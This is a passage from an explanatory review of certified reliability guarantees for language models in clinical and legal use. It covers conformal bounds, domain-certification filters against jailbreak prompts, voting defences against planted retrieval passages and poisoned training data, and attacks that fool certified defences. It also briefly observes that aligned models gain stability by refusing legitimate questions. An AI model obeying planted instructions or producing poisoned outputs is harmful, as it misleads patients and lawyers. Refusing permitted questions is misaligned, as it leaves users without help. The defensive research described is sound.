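Exchangeability fails when the new questions differ systematically from the old ones, for example when questions about blood thinners are ten times as common at a cardiology clinic as in the past cases. Calibrating separately for each type of question protects against this change. If the error rate is at most 10% within each type, the overall rate is at most 10% whatever the proportions, provided that the questions within each type remain similar to the past ones. Separate calibration doesn't help with types of question that nobody anticipated.

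*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on a system's average risk that allows for unanticipated changes up to a stated size. The bound holds at 90% confidence and applies to retrieval-augmented generation, where software finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt. In experiments with Llama-2-7b, the bound fell as the prompt included more retrieved examples.

They measure change by the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The bound rose steadily with the distance and remained informative up to a distance of 0.2. That would cover a type of question rising from 10% to about 32% of the total, or a completely new type reaching about 8%, if nothing else changed. This tolerance is useful for a clinic, although the clinic would have to estimate the distance for questions it hasn't seen yet.

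The certificate bounds a less useful quantity. The risk is one minus ROUGE-L, the same overlap measure that doesn't distinguish "no edema" from "mild edema". If the system writes several answers, only the best one counts toward the risk, so writing more can lower the certified risk without improving any of them. The tasks, such as writing email subject lines, were also far from medicine and law.

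None of the studies by Kang, Cherian, Quach or Mohri and their colleagues uses a legal dataset. Law would be a hard test for exchangeability, because answers correctly labelled last year can become wrong when a new statute passes. Long conversations are a problem in any field, and Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude them because each message depends on the ones before it.

### Is some error unavoidable?

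There are two well-known arguments that language models must sometimes be wrong. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli give a logical one in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They treat a model and the truth as computable functions from texts to texts, and call any difference between the two a hallucination. They list all the models, $h_1, h_2, \dots$, and all the inputs, $s_1, s_2, \dots$, and define the true answer to $s_i$ as a text that none of the first $i$ models outputs for $s_i$. Model $h_j$ is therefore wrong on every input from $s_j$ onwards.

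The proof is valid, but it uses a set of true answers constructed to make the models fail. It doesn't show that the true answers to questions about drug interactions have this property, or that failures would be common among the questions people ask. It also requires the model to give the true answer on every input, so "I don't know" counts as a failure.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, makes a statistical argument that is closer to practice. It covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and models that have had only their initial training on large amounts of text. If many such facts appear only once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all. A model that has to answer can only guess at those, and nearly all its guesses will be wrong. Under some further conditions, chiefly that the model's probabilities are well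 calibrated, its error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once, so if that share is 20%, the error rate is at least about 20%.

This suggests that a model is safer on interactions that appear in hundreds of guidelines than on one reported in a single case study. However, Kalai and colleagues do not conclude that hallucination is inevitable. A system that looks up answers in a correct, fixed database and otherwise responds "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

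"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist partly because many tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong or missing one, so guessing can't lower the score. The paper proposes deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a stated confidence level. At $t = 0.9$ the deduction is 9 points. If a model is 80% sure of its answer, its expected score is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it should abstain.

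### The price of declining to answer

Both arguments therefore allow for a system that is rarely wrong because it often declines to answer. How often it must decline depends on which error rate the certificate bounds. Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 50 of those wrong. It answered only 5% of all the questions wrongly, but half of the answers it gave were wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that some earlier work bounds the error rate across all questions, and argues for bounding the rate among answers given, since users can see whether the system answered. A hospital should insist on a bound on the error rate among answers given.

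There is a minimum price. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate when it answers everything and $\alpha$ the target. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a result by Kotte that any method which makes no assumptions about the distribution must then withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the answers, if $\mu$ is above $\alpha$. Simple counting gives the same number for a system that withholds only wrong answers, so the formula describes the ideal case. With $\mu = 20\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the system must decline at least 16% of questions. If it withholds two right answers for every wrong one, it must decline 53%. And if its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, withholding answers doesn't lower the error rate at all.

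Medical models seem far from the ideal case. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested a range of open and commercial models on two sets of medical exam questions. They used conformal prediction with a 90% target, calibrating on 30% of the questions and testing on the rest. Accuracy was lower when the sets of candidate answers were larger, so a large set is a useful warning sign. But even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain, and larger models and more advanced prompts brought little improvement.

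In one version of the test, GPT-4.1-mini deleted details needed to find the right answer. This affected the models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. A doctor would want the opposite, since missing information is a better reason for doubt than an extra answer option. The result is only suggestive, because the deleted details may not always have been essential and models may remember some questions from the public exam set. It still matters for triage, because complete exam questions and patients' first messages are not exchangeable, so a threshold set on exam questions carries no guarantee for those messages.

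Machcha and colleagues also had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of their study, because OpenAI doesn't reveal the token probabilities needed to compute the study's scores. A hospital could instead count agreement between repeated answers, as Mohri and Hashimoto did, though this takes several extra runs per question. Either way, the hospital should check whether the developer claims a guarantee. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its threshold for answering on held-out cases, but expressly claims no conformal guarantee for the resulting error rate, for example when the questions change.

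## Can guarantees be built around the model instead?

Developers can add parts outside the model, such as a threshold for declining to answer, a filter, a vote or a fixed rule. They can then prove something about what the whole system lets through, without proving anything about the LLM itself. If the outer part is simple enough to analyse completely, this approach avoids the loose bounds that make proofs through a large network fail.

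### Keeping a model on its subject

A hospital's chatbot for health questions should not help anyone plan tax fraud, whatever the prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a guarantee of this kind and an algorithm, VALID, that provides it. VALID adds a second, much smaller language model, the guide, which developers train only on texts about the permitted subject. When the LLM writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the software compares the LLM's probability of writing it, $L(y|x)$, with the guide's probability of writing the same text without any prompt, $G(y)$. It releases the answer if

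$$\log_2 \frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $N$ is the length of the answer in tokens and $k$ is a threshold. Otherwise the LLM tries again, up to $T$ times, and then the system declines to answer.

The bound takes one step. For any particular text $y$, either the test fails and the system never outputs $y$, or the test passes and $L(y|x)$ is at most $2^{kN}G(y)$. Each try therefore outputs $y$ with at most that probability, and $T$ tries with at most $T$ times as much:

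$$\text{for every prompt } x:\quad M(y|x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$$

Here $M$ is the complete system. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so nothing an attacker types can change the bound.

Suppose the guide assigns a probability of 1/1,024 per token to a 20-token piece of advice on tax fraud. With $k = 5$ and one try, the bound is $2^{100} \times 2^{-200} = 2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If an attacker gets the LLM to write this text with near certainty, the LLM's probability per token is about 1,024 times the guide's. The test's limit is 32 times, so the text fails. For the text to pass, the attacker would have to lower the LLM's probability to 1/32 per token, and then the LLM would almost never write it. A medical answer with a probability of 1/2 per token under the LLM and 1/16 under the guide passes easily, because the ratio is only 8.

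Smoothing certified robustness to about two changed tokens, whereas this bound covers every possible prompt. In the medical test, Emde and colleagues used Llama-3-8B with a guide of 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a biomedical research dataset, and used general-knowledge answers as off-domain texts. When the threshold limited the probability of each of these texts to at most $10^{-5}$, the system rejected 15% of proper medical answers.

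Any long text has a tiny probability under any model, so a small bound proves little by itself. Emde and colleagues compared the bounds with the probabilities that the unprotected LLM assigned to the same texts after ordinary prompts. At a setting that rejected 10% of medical answers, the bound was at least a million times smaller than the unprotected LLM's probability for 99% of the off-domain texts.

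The more serious weakness is that the bound applies to each text separately. For a service with ten requests a second, the paper suggests a bound of about $10^{-9}$ if the operator can tolerate one response a year from a set of off-domain texts. Ten requests a second is about 315 million a year, so this bound allows any one text to appear about once in three years. But a set of 1,000 such texts could together appear up to 315 times a year, and there are far more than 1,000 ways to word advice on tax fraud. The operator needs a bound on the total rate, which would come from adding up the bounds over all off-domain texts, but the paper concedes that nobody can compute this sum. Nobody can list all the off-domain texts either, so the reported $10^{-5}$ holds for the sample and only approximates the rest.

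*Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts with a guide that already has general language training, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and trains it further on 20,000 medical answers and 20,000 off-domain ones. One version raises the guide's probability for medical text and lowers it for other text. Another turns the guide into a classifier that scores how medical a text looks. The table gives the share of PubMedQA questions for which the LLM chose the right option and the filter also accepted the dataset's correct written answer.

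| System | No certificate | Bound of $10^{-5}$ per text | Bound of $10^{-10}$ per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guide, tested by Emde and colleagues | 73.4% | 66.7% | 47.7% |
| Original guide, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 72.5% | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| Pretrained guide, adjusted probabilities | 72.5% | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| Pretrained guide, classifier | 72.5% | 72.4% | 72.4% |

The two teams' results for the original guide differ widely. This may be because the teams collected different off-domain samples, and the least favourable text in a sample determines the threshold. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their filtering may have missed some medical texts, and a single one could make the system reject many good answers. A hospital can therefore compare these certificates only if they use the same sample.

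For the classifier's nearly perfect row, the inequality still holds for each text, because the argument works for any positive score that doesn't depend on the prompt. But the scores are not probabilities and don't add up to 1 over all texts, so they are even less useful for bounding the total.

What counts as off-domain depends on the developers' choice of examples. In one test, Zhang and colleagues had a model disguise 100 mathematics problems as medical stories, including dosage calculations. They count the classifier's rejection of all 100 as a success, but a hospital might well want those questions answered.

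An answer can also stay on the subject and be wrong. "These two drugs are safe together" is a medical sentence whether it is about rosuvastatin or simvastatin. Emde and colleagues say their guide mostly can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. The guide also doesn't take the question into account, so on a tax chatbot "Once a year" would pass as an answer to how often somebody should shower.

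Zhang and colleagues tested the first problem by inverting the answers to PubMedQA questions and having Llama-3-8B write convincing explanations for the false versions. Given one true and one false answer, the original guide would rank them correctly about 80% of the time, and the classifier about 92%. Some of that improvement may come from writing style, since the classifier's off-domain training texts included answers by another Llama model. Even if none of it does, 92% is a test result and doesn't limit how many false medical answers could get through.

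### Voting over separate passages

In retrieval-augmented generation, a single bad passage can control the answer, for example through a planted instruction to ignore the user's question. RobustRAG, a method introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits this damage. It gives each passage to the LLM separately and combines the answers, so a planted passage can corrupt only one of those answers.

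Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question, and an attacker plants one that pushes the lowest-ranked genuine passage off the list. Of the nine genuine passages left, six lead to "no" and three to "yes". The planted passage can add at most one vote to "yes", so "no" wins by at least six to four. In general, $k'$ planted passages cannot change the answer if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is greater than $k'$.

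For free text, the software can extract keywords from each answer and count every keyword once per answer. It keeps those that reach a minimum count and asks the LLM to write a final answer from them alone. Suppose the minimum is three and the attacker controls one passage. A keyword from three or more genuine answers is always kept, and a new keyword planted by the attacker never is. The attacker can only decide whether to keep keywords that appear in exactly two genuine answers. The certifier runs the LLM on every combination of these keywords and takes the worst result. If there are more than 15 of them, which would mean over 32,000 combinations, it certifies nothing.

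A second version combines the answers as the LLM writes them. At each step, the software adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages. A planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so it can't overturn the top token's lead if that lead is large enough. If the lead is too small, the software can use the token the LLM would have chosen without any documents.

With one planted passage among ten, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had certified accuracies of 69–71% on multiple-choice questions and 26–38% on short-answer questions. On one set of short-answer questions, keyword voting with Mistral had 71% accuracy without an attack and 38% certified accuracy, while ordinary retrieval had 69% accuracy and no guarantee. The defence took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long. With five planted passages among ten, there was no guarantee.

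The models are old and each test had at most 100 questions, so the percentages matter less than the method. Xiang and colleagues counted a short answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, so "not contraindicated" would pass when the reference answer is "contraindicated". For some biographies in a third test, they checked only 100 randomly chosen responses out of all the possible ones. The lowest score among those 100 may be higher than the true worst case, so those figures are estimates rather than certificates.

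The certifier also needs the right answer and a set of passages known to be genuine. It can therefore measure how robust the system is on a test set, but it cannot certify the answer to a lawyer's new question.

In law, voting can also reject a correct passage because the others are out of date. If a court overturned a precedent last month, nine of the ten retrieved passages may still state the old rule, and the method would outvote the correct one just as it would a planted one. Processing passages separately also causes problems when an answer depends on combining them, such as when one gives a limitation period and another gives an exception to it. The software can group passages, but a planted passage then corrupts its whole group, and fewer groups are left to vote.

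### Voting over separate training data

The same idea can protect a model from poisoned training data, meaning examples that someone has planted or altered to change its behaviour. Developers split the training data into separate parts, called shards, train one model on each and let the models vote. A changed training item affects only the model whose shard contains it. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the answer tolerates $k$ changed items when

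$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1$$

With 41 votes against 20, the lead is 21, so $k = 10$. After ten switched votes the result is 31 to 30 and the answer stands. An eleventh would reverse it. (For planted passages the lead only had to exceed $k'$, because a planted passage adds a vote without taking one from the winner.)

This rule works for labels. Ghitu and Wicker extend it to generated text with an algorithm called Targeted Partition Aggregation. The models vote on the first token, then all continue from the winning token and vote on the next. Each vote has its own limit on how many changed items it can withstand. If the number of changes stays within the smallest limit, the first token can't change, so every model starts on the second token from the same text, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. This avoids the unsound shortcut of certifying each token as though the earlier ones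 were fixed.

The algorithm can also count how many changes it would take to force one particular harmful token, which is often more than it takes to change the answer at all. Suppose 20 models vote on what to mix with bleach: 13 for water, 5 for vinegar and 2 for ammonia. Water leads by 8 votes, so the ordinary rule guarantees "water" against up to three changes. To make ammonia win, an attacker does best by moving votes from water to ammonia. Water would still lead ammonia 8 to 7 after five changes, so forcing "ammonia" takes at least six. But the attacker could get "vinegar" with fewer, and bleach with vinegar also gives off a toxic gas, so the guarantee protects only against the outputs listed as harmful.

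That limitation matters less when the output comes from a short list of options. In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker used 500 models to choose which of 150 software tools an assistant should call. Each was the same small language model, fine-tuned on its own 100 examples. For the median request, an attacker would have had to change 249 of the 50,000 training examples to make the assistant choose another tool. Without any attack, the assistant picked the right tool 67% of the time, and the certificate applied to its wrong choices as well.

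The guarantees were much weaker for free text. In a second experiment, with 20 models, ordinary voting guaranteed that, on average, only about the first six tokens of a response would stay the same if one training item changed, and half a token or less if nine changed. The algorithm could guarantee that a specific harmful response would not be completed within about 20 to 25 tokens if one item changed, and within 8 to 9 tokens if nine changed.

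The computation required is another obstacle. One model took 0.3 seconds per request, while 500 models took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor. Running all 500 at once would restore the original speed but would take far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system up to six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median tolerance to 163 changes.

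The guarantee also covers only the additional training. All the voters start from the same original model, so if somebody poisoned the data used to train it, every voter could inherit the fault and the vote would offer no protection. A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model on its own records could use this method to guard against poisoning in those records, but not in the data that the seller used.

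### Checks that follow fixed rules

Some failures are easier to prevent with ordinary software. If a program looks up every case that a legal answer cites and withholds the answer when one is missing from the database, no answer with an invented case can reach the lawyer. This guarantee holds as long as the program finds every citation and the database is right. It covers the part of the legal specification that requires cited authorities to exist. With up-to-date records, it can also cover whether a statute is in force, but it doesn't cover whether the authority supports the answer.

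A program can enforce a dose limit in the same way. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, which verifies the software around an LLM and not the LLM itself, illustrates this with apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. In its example, a patient's creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is 22 mL/min, and the rule requires at least 25. Even if the LLM's output places the patient within the permitted range, a program that compares 22 with 25 always blocks the recommendation.

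Longer rules can be written in formal logic. The condition in the limitation example, $t \le b + T_s$, is such a rule, and a solver can check whether "the client can still sue" follows from it and the facts of the case. Amazon Web Services sells Automated Reasoning checks, a service that translates a company's policy document into logical rules and tests answers against them. Formal methods are easier to apply when the rules are already formal, as they are in Cedar, Amazon's language for stating who may access what. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* lists Cedar as an industrial use of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

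### The translation problem

The proof covers the formal rule and the values that go into it. A person or a model still has to translate the guideline into a rule and the patient's note into values, and no proof covers those translations.

Suppose, again with invented law, that State A allows six years for a written contract but three for an oral one. A client writes, "We agreed everything on the phone and he confirmed it by email." The deadline is 10 May 2027 if the translator sets "written contract" to true, but was 10 May 2024 if it sets it to false. The solver can prove either answer, depending on that setting, but it doesn't check whether the email makes this a written contract, which is the legal judgement the client's case depends on.

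Guidelines contain the same difficulty, such as the advice to avoid clarithromycin with atorvastatin "if possible". A rule that forbids the combination is too strict, and a rule that allows it omits the warning. A better rule would depend on whether a suitable alternative exists, but the program would also need that fact about the patient. Even in the apixaban example, the limit of 25 is a one-line summary of a drug label, and a pharmacist would have to check it against the full text.

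Small translation errors add up. If a check depends on five facts from a patient's note and a model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time, all five are right in only about 90% of cases (assuming the errors are independent). Not all of the other 10% lead to wrong advice, but the proof can't be used to identify the ones that do.

A hospital can reduce the problem by having specialists approve the rules once and by taking values from structured records instead of free text. The remaining translation is a classification task, which the hospital can test on a random sample using the statistical bounds described earlier. Those bounds limit the combined guarantee, even if the logic is certain.

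### What the proof-carrying certificates prove

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, a preprint by a single author at the company Ascendr, deals with this problem by listing the assumptions behind each proof. It separates results that Lean has checked from those that are only written out as a specification.

| Part | What it is meant to guarantee | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction gate | An answer goes out only if few enough of its claims conflict with the retrieved documents | Proved, assuming that models split the answer into claims and judge the evidence correctly |
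| Rewording bound | Listed rewordings move a similarity score by no more than a stated amount | Proved, assuming that the list is right and two standard mathematical facts |
| Agent actions | Each action meets its stated conditions | Proved without added assumptions |
| Trimmed answers | The claims that remain satisfy every listed constraint | Proved |
| Stability of a whole pipeline | Small changes at the start stay small at the end | Proved for two steps, only specified for more |
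| Assurance card | One record with each answer that states the verdict and the evidence | Only specified |

The proof for the contradiction gate is very short. The software releases an answer only when the weighted share of contradicted or disputed claims is at or below a limit, and the theorem states that every released answer meets this limit. A language model does the hard part, which is deciding whether a document contradicts a claim. The paper lists five assumptions that mathematics can't remove, most of them about the judgement of a model or a person, and proposes that anyone who relies on a certificate should ask for test evidence for each.

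The proofs in the "agent actions" row need no added assumptions, but they cover only the conditions someone has written down. In a test on a simulated file system, the checks blocked only 67% of the unsafe actions that the experimenter had inserted, because no condition covered the rest. The checks still did much better than a list of forbidden commands, which blocked 28%, and they blocked no harmless actions.

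On general-knowledge questions, the contradiction gate caught every inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. The author had revised the hypotheses several times before this run, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence than the perfect score. The rewording certificates did well on long paragraphs but poorly on short questions. For 70% to 80% of the short questions, at least one meaning-changing edit was as close to the original as some meaning-preserving edit. A pharmacist's one-line question about two drugs would probably have the same problem. None of the tests used clinical or legal data.

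In one of the paper's clinical examples, a trimmed answer satisfies every formal constraint and still goes wrong. The original answer contains a diagnosis, a recommended drug, how often to take it, a statement that the patient's allergies pose no problem, and a follow-up plan. The documents contradict the allergy statement, so the software removes it, and it also removes the drug because a rule makes the prescription depend on the allergy check. It removes the follow-up plan for lack of support. No constraint ties the dose frequency to the drug, so the frequency stays in the answer with the diagnosis, and the doctor reads how often to give a drug that the answer no longer names.

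### Withholding is easier than correcting

Most of these layers can only remove answers. VALID declines to answer, the citation check withholds answers, and the contradiction gate blocks or trims them. This makes the released answers more reliable, as the conformal thresholds did, but it doesn't supply the right answer when the model lacks it.

InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a trade publication article about extracting records, reports the same pattern in a benchmark of six such layers. Voting and self-correction only held back doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. The article recommends tracking yield, the share of records that come out usable, alongside accuracy.

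Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. A checking layer stops 80 of the 100 wrong answers, but also 45 right ones. The error rate among released answers falls from 10% to 2.3%. That reduction may be well worth having, but users now receive 855 right answers instead of 900, and someone, possibly an overworked clinician, has to deal with the 125 unanswered questions.

Voting can help when each vote comes from a separate passage. When Xiang and colleagues planted an instruction in one of ten passages, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on one set of questions was 1% with ordinary retrieval and 64% with keyword voting, the same as without an attack. Voting recovered the right answers because the other nine passages were still sound. Repeated answers from one model often share the same mistake, which is probably why voting did so little in the InfoQ benchmark. When most of the votes share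 a mistake, voting makes the wrong answer look more certain instead of correcting it.

InfoQ found more benefit in replacing generated text with fixed lookups. For the simvastatin question, the LLM could extract the two drug names and a pharmacist-approved table could supply the answer. The LLM then cannot invent an interaction or tone down a warning. It can still misread the question, and the benchmark likewise found that the initial extraction limited how much usable output the system could produce. The system can safely decline if the patient uses a brand name that isn't in the table, but if the LLM matches that name to the wrong drug, the lookup returns a correct answer about a drug the patient doesn't take.

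## What does a valid certificate leave uncovered?

A certificate can be valid while the answer it covers is wrong. Cullen and colleagues give this as one reason certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. The proof behind a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest change of label. Researchers usually present the radius as a distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered to make the model fail, but the two are the same only if the model's current label is right. If a model wrongly labels the simvastatin question "safe together", a radius of two tokens guarantees the same wrong label for every version with up to two replaced tokens, and the nearest change of label may correct the error.

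An extreme example is a hypothetical classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label a probability of 75%. With noise of spread 0.5, the smoothing formula for images correctly certifies a radius of $0.5 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.75) \approx 0.34$ around every possible image, even though the classifier is useless.

A language model can have a strong robustness guarantee because it refuses to answer. Ghitu and Wicker were surprised that some of their guarantees against poisoned training data were much stronger than others. When they read the responses, they found that well-aligned models tended to refuse or give the same stock apology, which is very hard to change. A refusal may be the right response to a harmful request, but it doesn't help a pharmacist with a legitimate question.

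*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends certification and uses a measure called verified robust accuracy. (ℓp refers to a family of ways to measure the size of a change.) Verified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate. If 30% of the drug pairs in a test are unsafe together, a constant model that always answers "not safe" has a certificate for every question but a verified robust accuracy of only 30%. Calculating this measure requires known answers, so it can't be used to check the answer to a new question.

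### Certificates on manipulated inputs

An attacker can exploit this gap. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, altered images so that a smoothed classifier mislabelled them and still issued certificates. The changes were large in total but hard to notice, such as smooth shifts that slightly darkened or lightened parts of a picture. They searched for images whose noisy copies nearly all received the same wrong label, because that agreement produces a large certified radius.

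In one example, the altered image had a radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the original. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger average radii at all four noise levels. Ghiasi and colleagues present this as the general result, but their table shows the opposite at two of the three noise levels on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs. They tried only ten of the possible wrong labels on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found altered images with larger radii. Either way, a large radius is not evidence that an image is genuine.

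Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that small changes to the altered image will not change its label. Similarly, a contract reviewer could issue a valid certificate for a clause that the other side has completely rewritten.

Mangal and colleagues prove what looks like the opposite, that an input with a certificate is not adversarial. Suppose the certificate around the received text $x$ covers two replaced tokens, and the attacker replaced at most two tokens of the original $x_0$. Then $x_0$ lies within the radius around $x$, so

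$$f(x_0) = f(x)$$

and the attack achieved nothing. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the radius, which Ghiasi and colleagues did not do. The theorem also doesn't establish that $f(x_0)$ was right. It is useful mainly where something outside the model limits the attacker, such as a web form with a single short field that users can edit.

A published radius can even help an attacker, who can skip the certified region and search beyond it. Cullen and colleagues make this argument in *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They think the only reliable signal is a missing certificate. A hospital could therefore send cases without a certificate to a human reviewer. But sound methods often fail to certify harmless inputs, and Mangal and colleagues warn that attackers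 can trigger such failures deliberately. Reviewers could then have too many cases to read.

### Measuring the wrong kind of change

A certificate and an attacker may also measure changes differently. For an image with $d$ colour values, the ℓp size of a change $\Delta$ is

$$\lVert \Delta \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} |\Delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary straight-line distance, and as $p$ grows towards infinity it becomes the largest change to any single value. Cullen and colleagues show that a certificate with radius $r_p$ in one measure protects against an attacker who uses another measure, $q$, only up to

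$$r_q = \min\left(d^{\,1/q - 1/p},\, 1\right) r_p$$

That is why the straight-line radius of 1.03 in the X-ray example covered a change to every colour value at once only if each value changed by less than one step. Conversely, a certificate that covers a one-step change to every value doesn't cover a two-step change to a single value.

The conversion may leave no guarantee for text, whereas it preserves at least some for images. A radius measured in replaced tokens excludes inserted sentences, reordered sections and most paraphrases, as in the example of the 2,000-token clinical note. Even a radius of 200 tokens would not cover one inserted word.

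Edit distance also counts insertions and deletions, and Cullen and colleagues mention work that uses it to certify sequence classifiers. Such a certificate for text could cover the inserted word, but moving a 30-token paragraph to the top of a note could still take 60 edits, 30 to delete it and 30 to reinsert it. Combining certificates doesn't fully solve the problem either. If one covers two replaced tokens and another covers 20 tokens added at the end, an attack that replaces one token and adds one is outside both.

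### Why equal meaning has no formal definition

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that the obvious remedy, a distance that measures meaning, is as hard to build perfectly as the task itself is to solve. A perfect distance, by their definition, places every input nearer to all inputs with the same correct label than to any input with a different one.

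Suppose such a distance existed for questions of the form "Are these two drugs safe together?" Given one solved example where the answer is yes and one where it is no, any new question would be nearer to the example with the same answer. Comparing the two distances would then answer every question of this kind, so the distance would already have to encode all the pharmacology needed to answer them.

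This rules out a perfect distance, but a partial definition can still be useful. The clinic's 720 versions of one patient's message can be defined without a distance, but oncologists must approve them, and no general formula can replace their judgement.

Tramèr and colleagues also show what happens when a certificate uses an imperfect measure of distance. They took a classifier of handwritten digits that was certified on 87% of the test images to keep its correct label even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then altered images within that limit to turn one digit into another. People gave a new label to 88% of the images altered by hand, and the classifier agreed with people on only 12%. For images altered automatically, people relabelled 37% and the classifier agreed with them on 60%. The classifier was wrong about as often as people changed their labels, because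 the certificate guaranteed that its own label would stay the same.

A limit of 0.4 is generous, and researchers can't certify photographs that far. In text, however, changing even one word can change the meaning. "Hypokalaemia" means too little potassium in the blood and "hyperkalaemia" too much. Doctors may give potassium for the first, but it could kill a patient with the second. In a contract, changing "the buyer may cancel within 14 days" to "after 14 days" makes a cancellation on day 10 invalid. "The landlord must compensate the tenant" and "the tenant must compensate the landlord" contain the same words but put the obligation on different people. By contrast, *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) gives replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea" as an example of a change that should make no difference, although it replaces three words with one.

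Dictionaries help only a little in checking whether a synonym substitution preserves meaning, because a listed synonym may not fit the context. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) therefore treats a listing in WordNet, a database of word meanings, as a minimum requirement.

A related problem with embeddings is that a verified region may contain sentences with different meanings. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) give an example in *NLP Verification*, using a classifier that detects when users ask whether they are talking to a human. One user wrote "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot. If a verified region contains both sentences, the proof guarantees that the classifier treats them alike.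 Nobody can list the sentences in a region to check for such mistakes. A smaller region is easier to verify but contains fewer of the sentences people write.

Another option is to have a second model decide whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains safety filters to score paraphrases consistently, uses an LLM judge to discard any that change the meaning. Mangal and colleagues object that an attacker could fool the judge and the classifier together, so a certificate that relies on the judge is unsound. This objection is convincing when the judge works unsupervised, but it matters much less when the judge only drafts a list that clinicians then check.

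Too much stability is also a practical problem. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on questions about risky prescriptions. Some questions came in pairs, where changing a fact such as the patient's age or kidney function changed whether a safety rule applied. On average, models answered both questions correctly in 20.0% of the pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.3%. Models often mentioned the new fact in their explanation but kept the old warning.

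An answer was marked correct only if it selected exactly the right set of options, and many of the models were small. Newer models may do better. But if the changed fact lies within a certified radius, failing in this way helps a model qualify for a stability certificate.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a model's answer should change when its input does. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) took medical questions with accompanying evidence and replaced the treatment named in both with a counterfactual one. Models given the evidence mostly answered as before. A hospital that wants a model to follow the documents it receives would need a different specification from one that wants the model to question them.

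### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate applies to the system that was certified, and that system may soon change. Schwinn and colleagues list differences that make robustness results hard to compare even for the same model, including the template that arranges a conversation into a prompt, the way text is split into tokens, the software for attention, and quantisation, which compresses the weights. Companies also replace whole models. The table shows how such changes affect different certificates. "Void" means that the guarantee no longer applies, although the property may still hold.

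| Change | Network proof or smoothing | Error rate or conformal threshold | Filter or fixed rule outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated model | void | void | holds |
| New system prompt | void, unless the certificate covered it | void | holds |
| Quantised weights or different hardware | void, unless the certificate allowed for it | void | holds if it checks the version that runs |
| Much longer inputs | not covered | covered only if the sample included them | holds |
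| Hidden reasoning switched on | void | void | holds for the final answer |
| New tools or changed documents | void, unless the certificate covered them | void | holds if it checks every action |

An operator can keep smoothing certificates up to date by computing a new one for each input on the current system, but each certificate takes many runs of the model.

The guarantees in the last column hold up best because they don't depend on how the LLM behaves. In VALID, the filter that keeps a chatbot on its subject, the bound $2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y)$ depends on the small guide model but not on the LLM. A developer can therefore replace the LLM without redoing the proof, although the filter may then reject more good answers. The proof still requires the filter to use the probabilities of the version that writes the answer, so it fails if a quantised model writes the answer and the original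 model scores it.

When the input is long, the chat software may also shorten or summarise the earlier part of the conversation to make it fit. The model could then read a question about amoxicillin without seeing the penicillin allergy mentioned in the first message.

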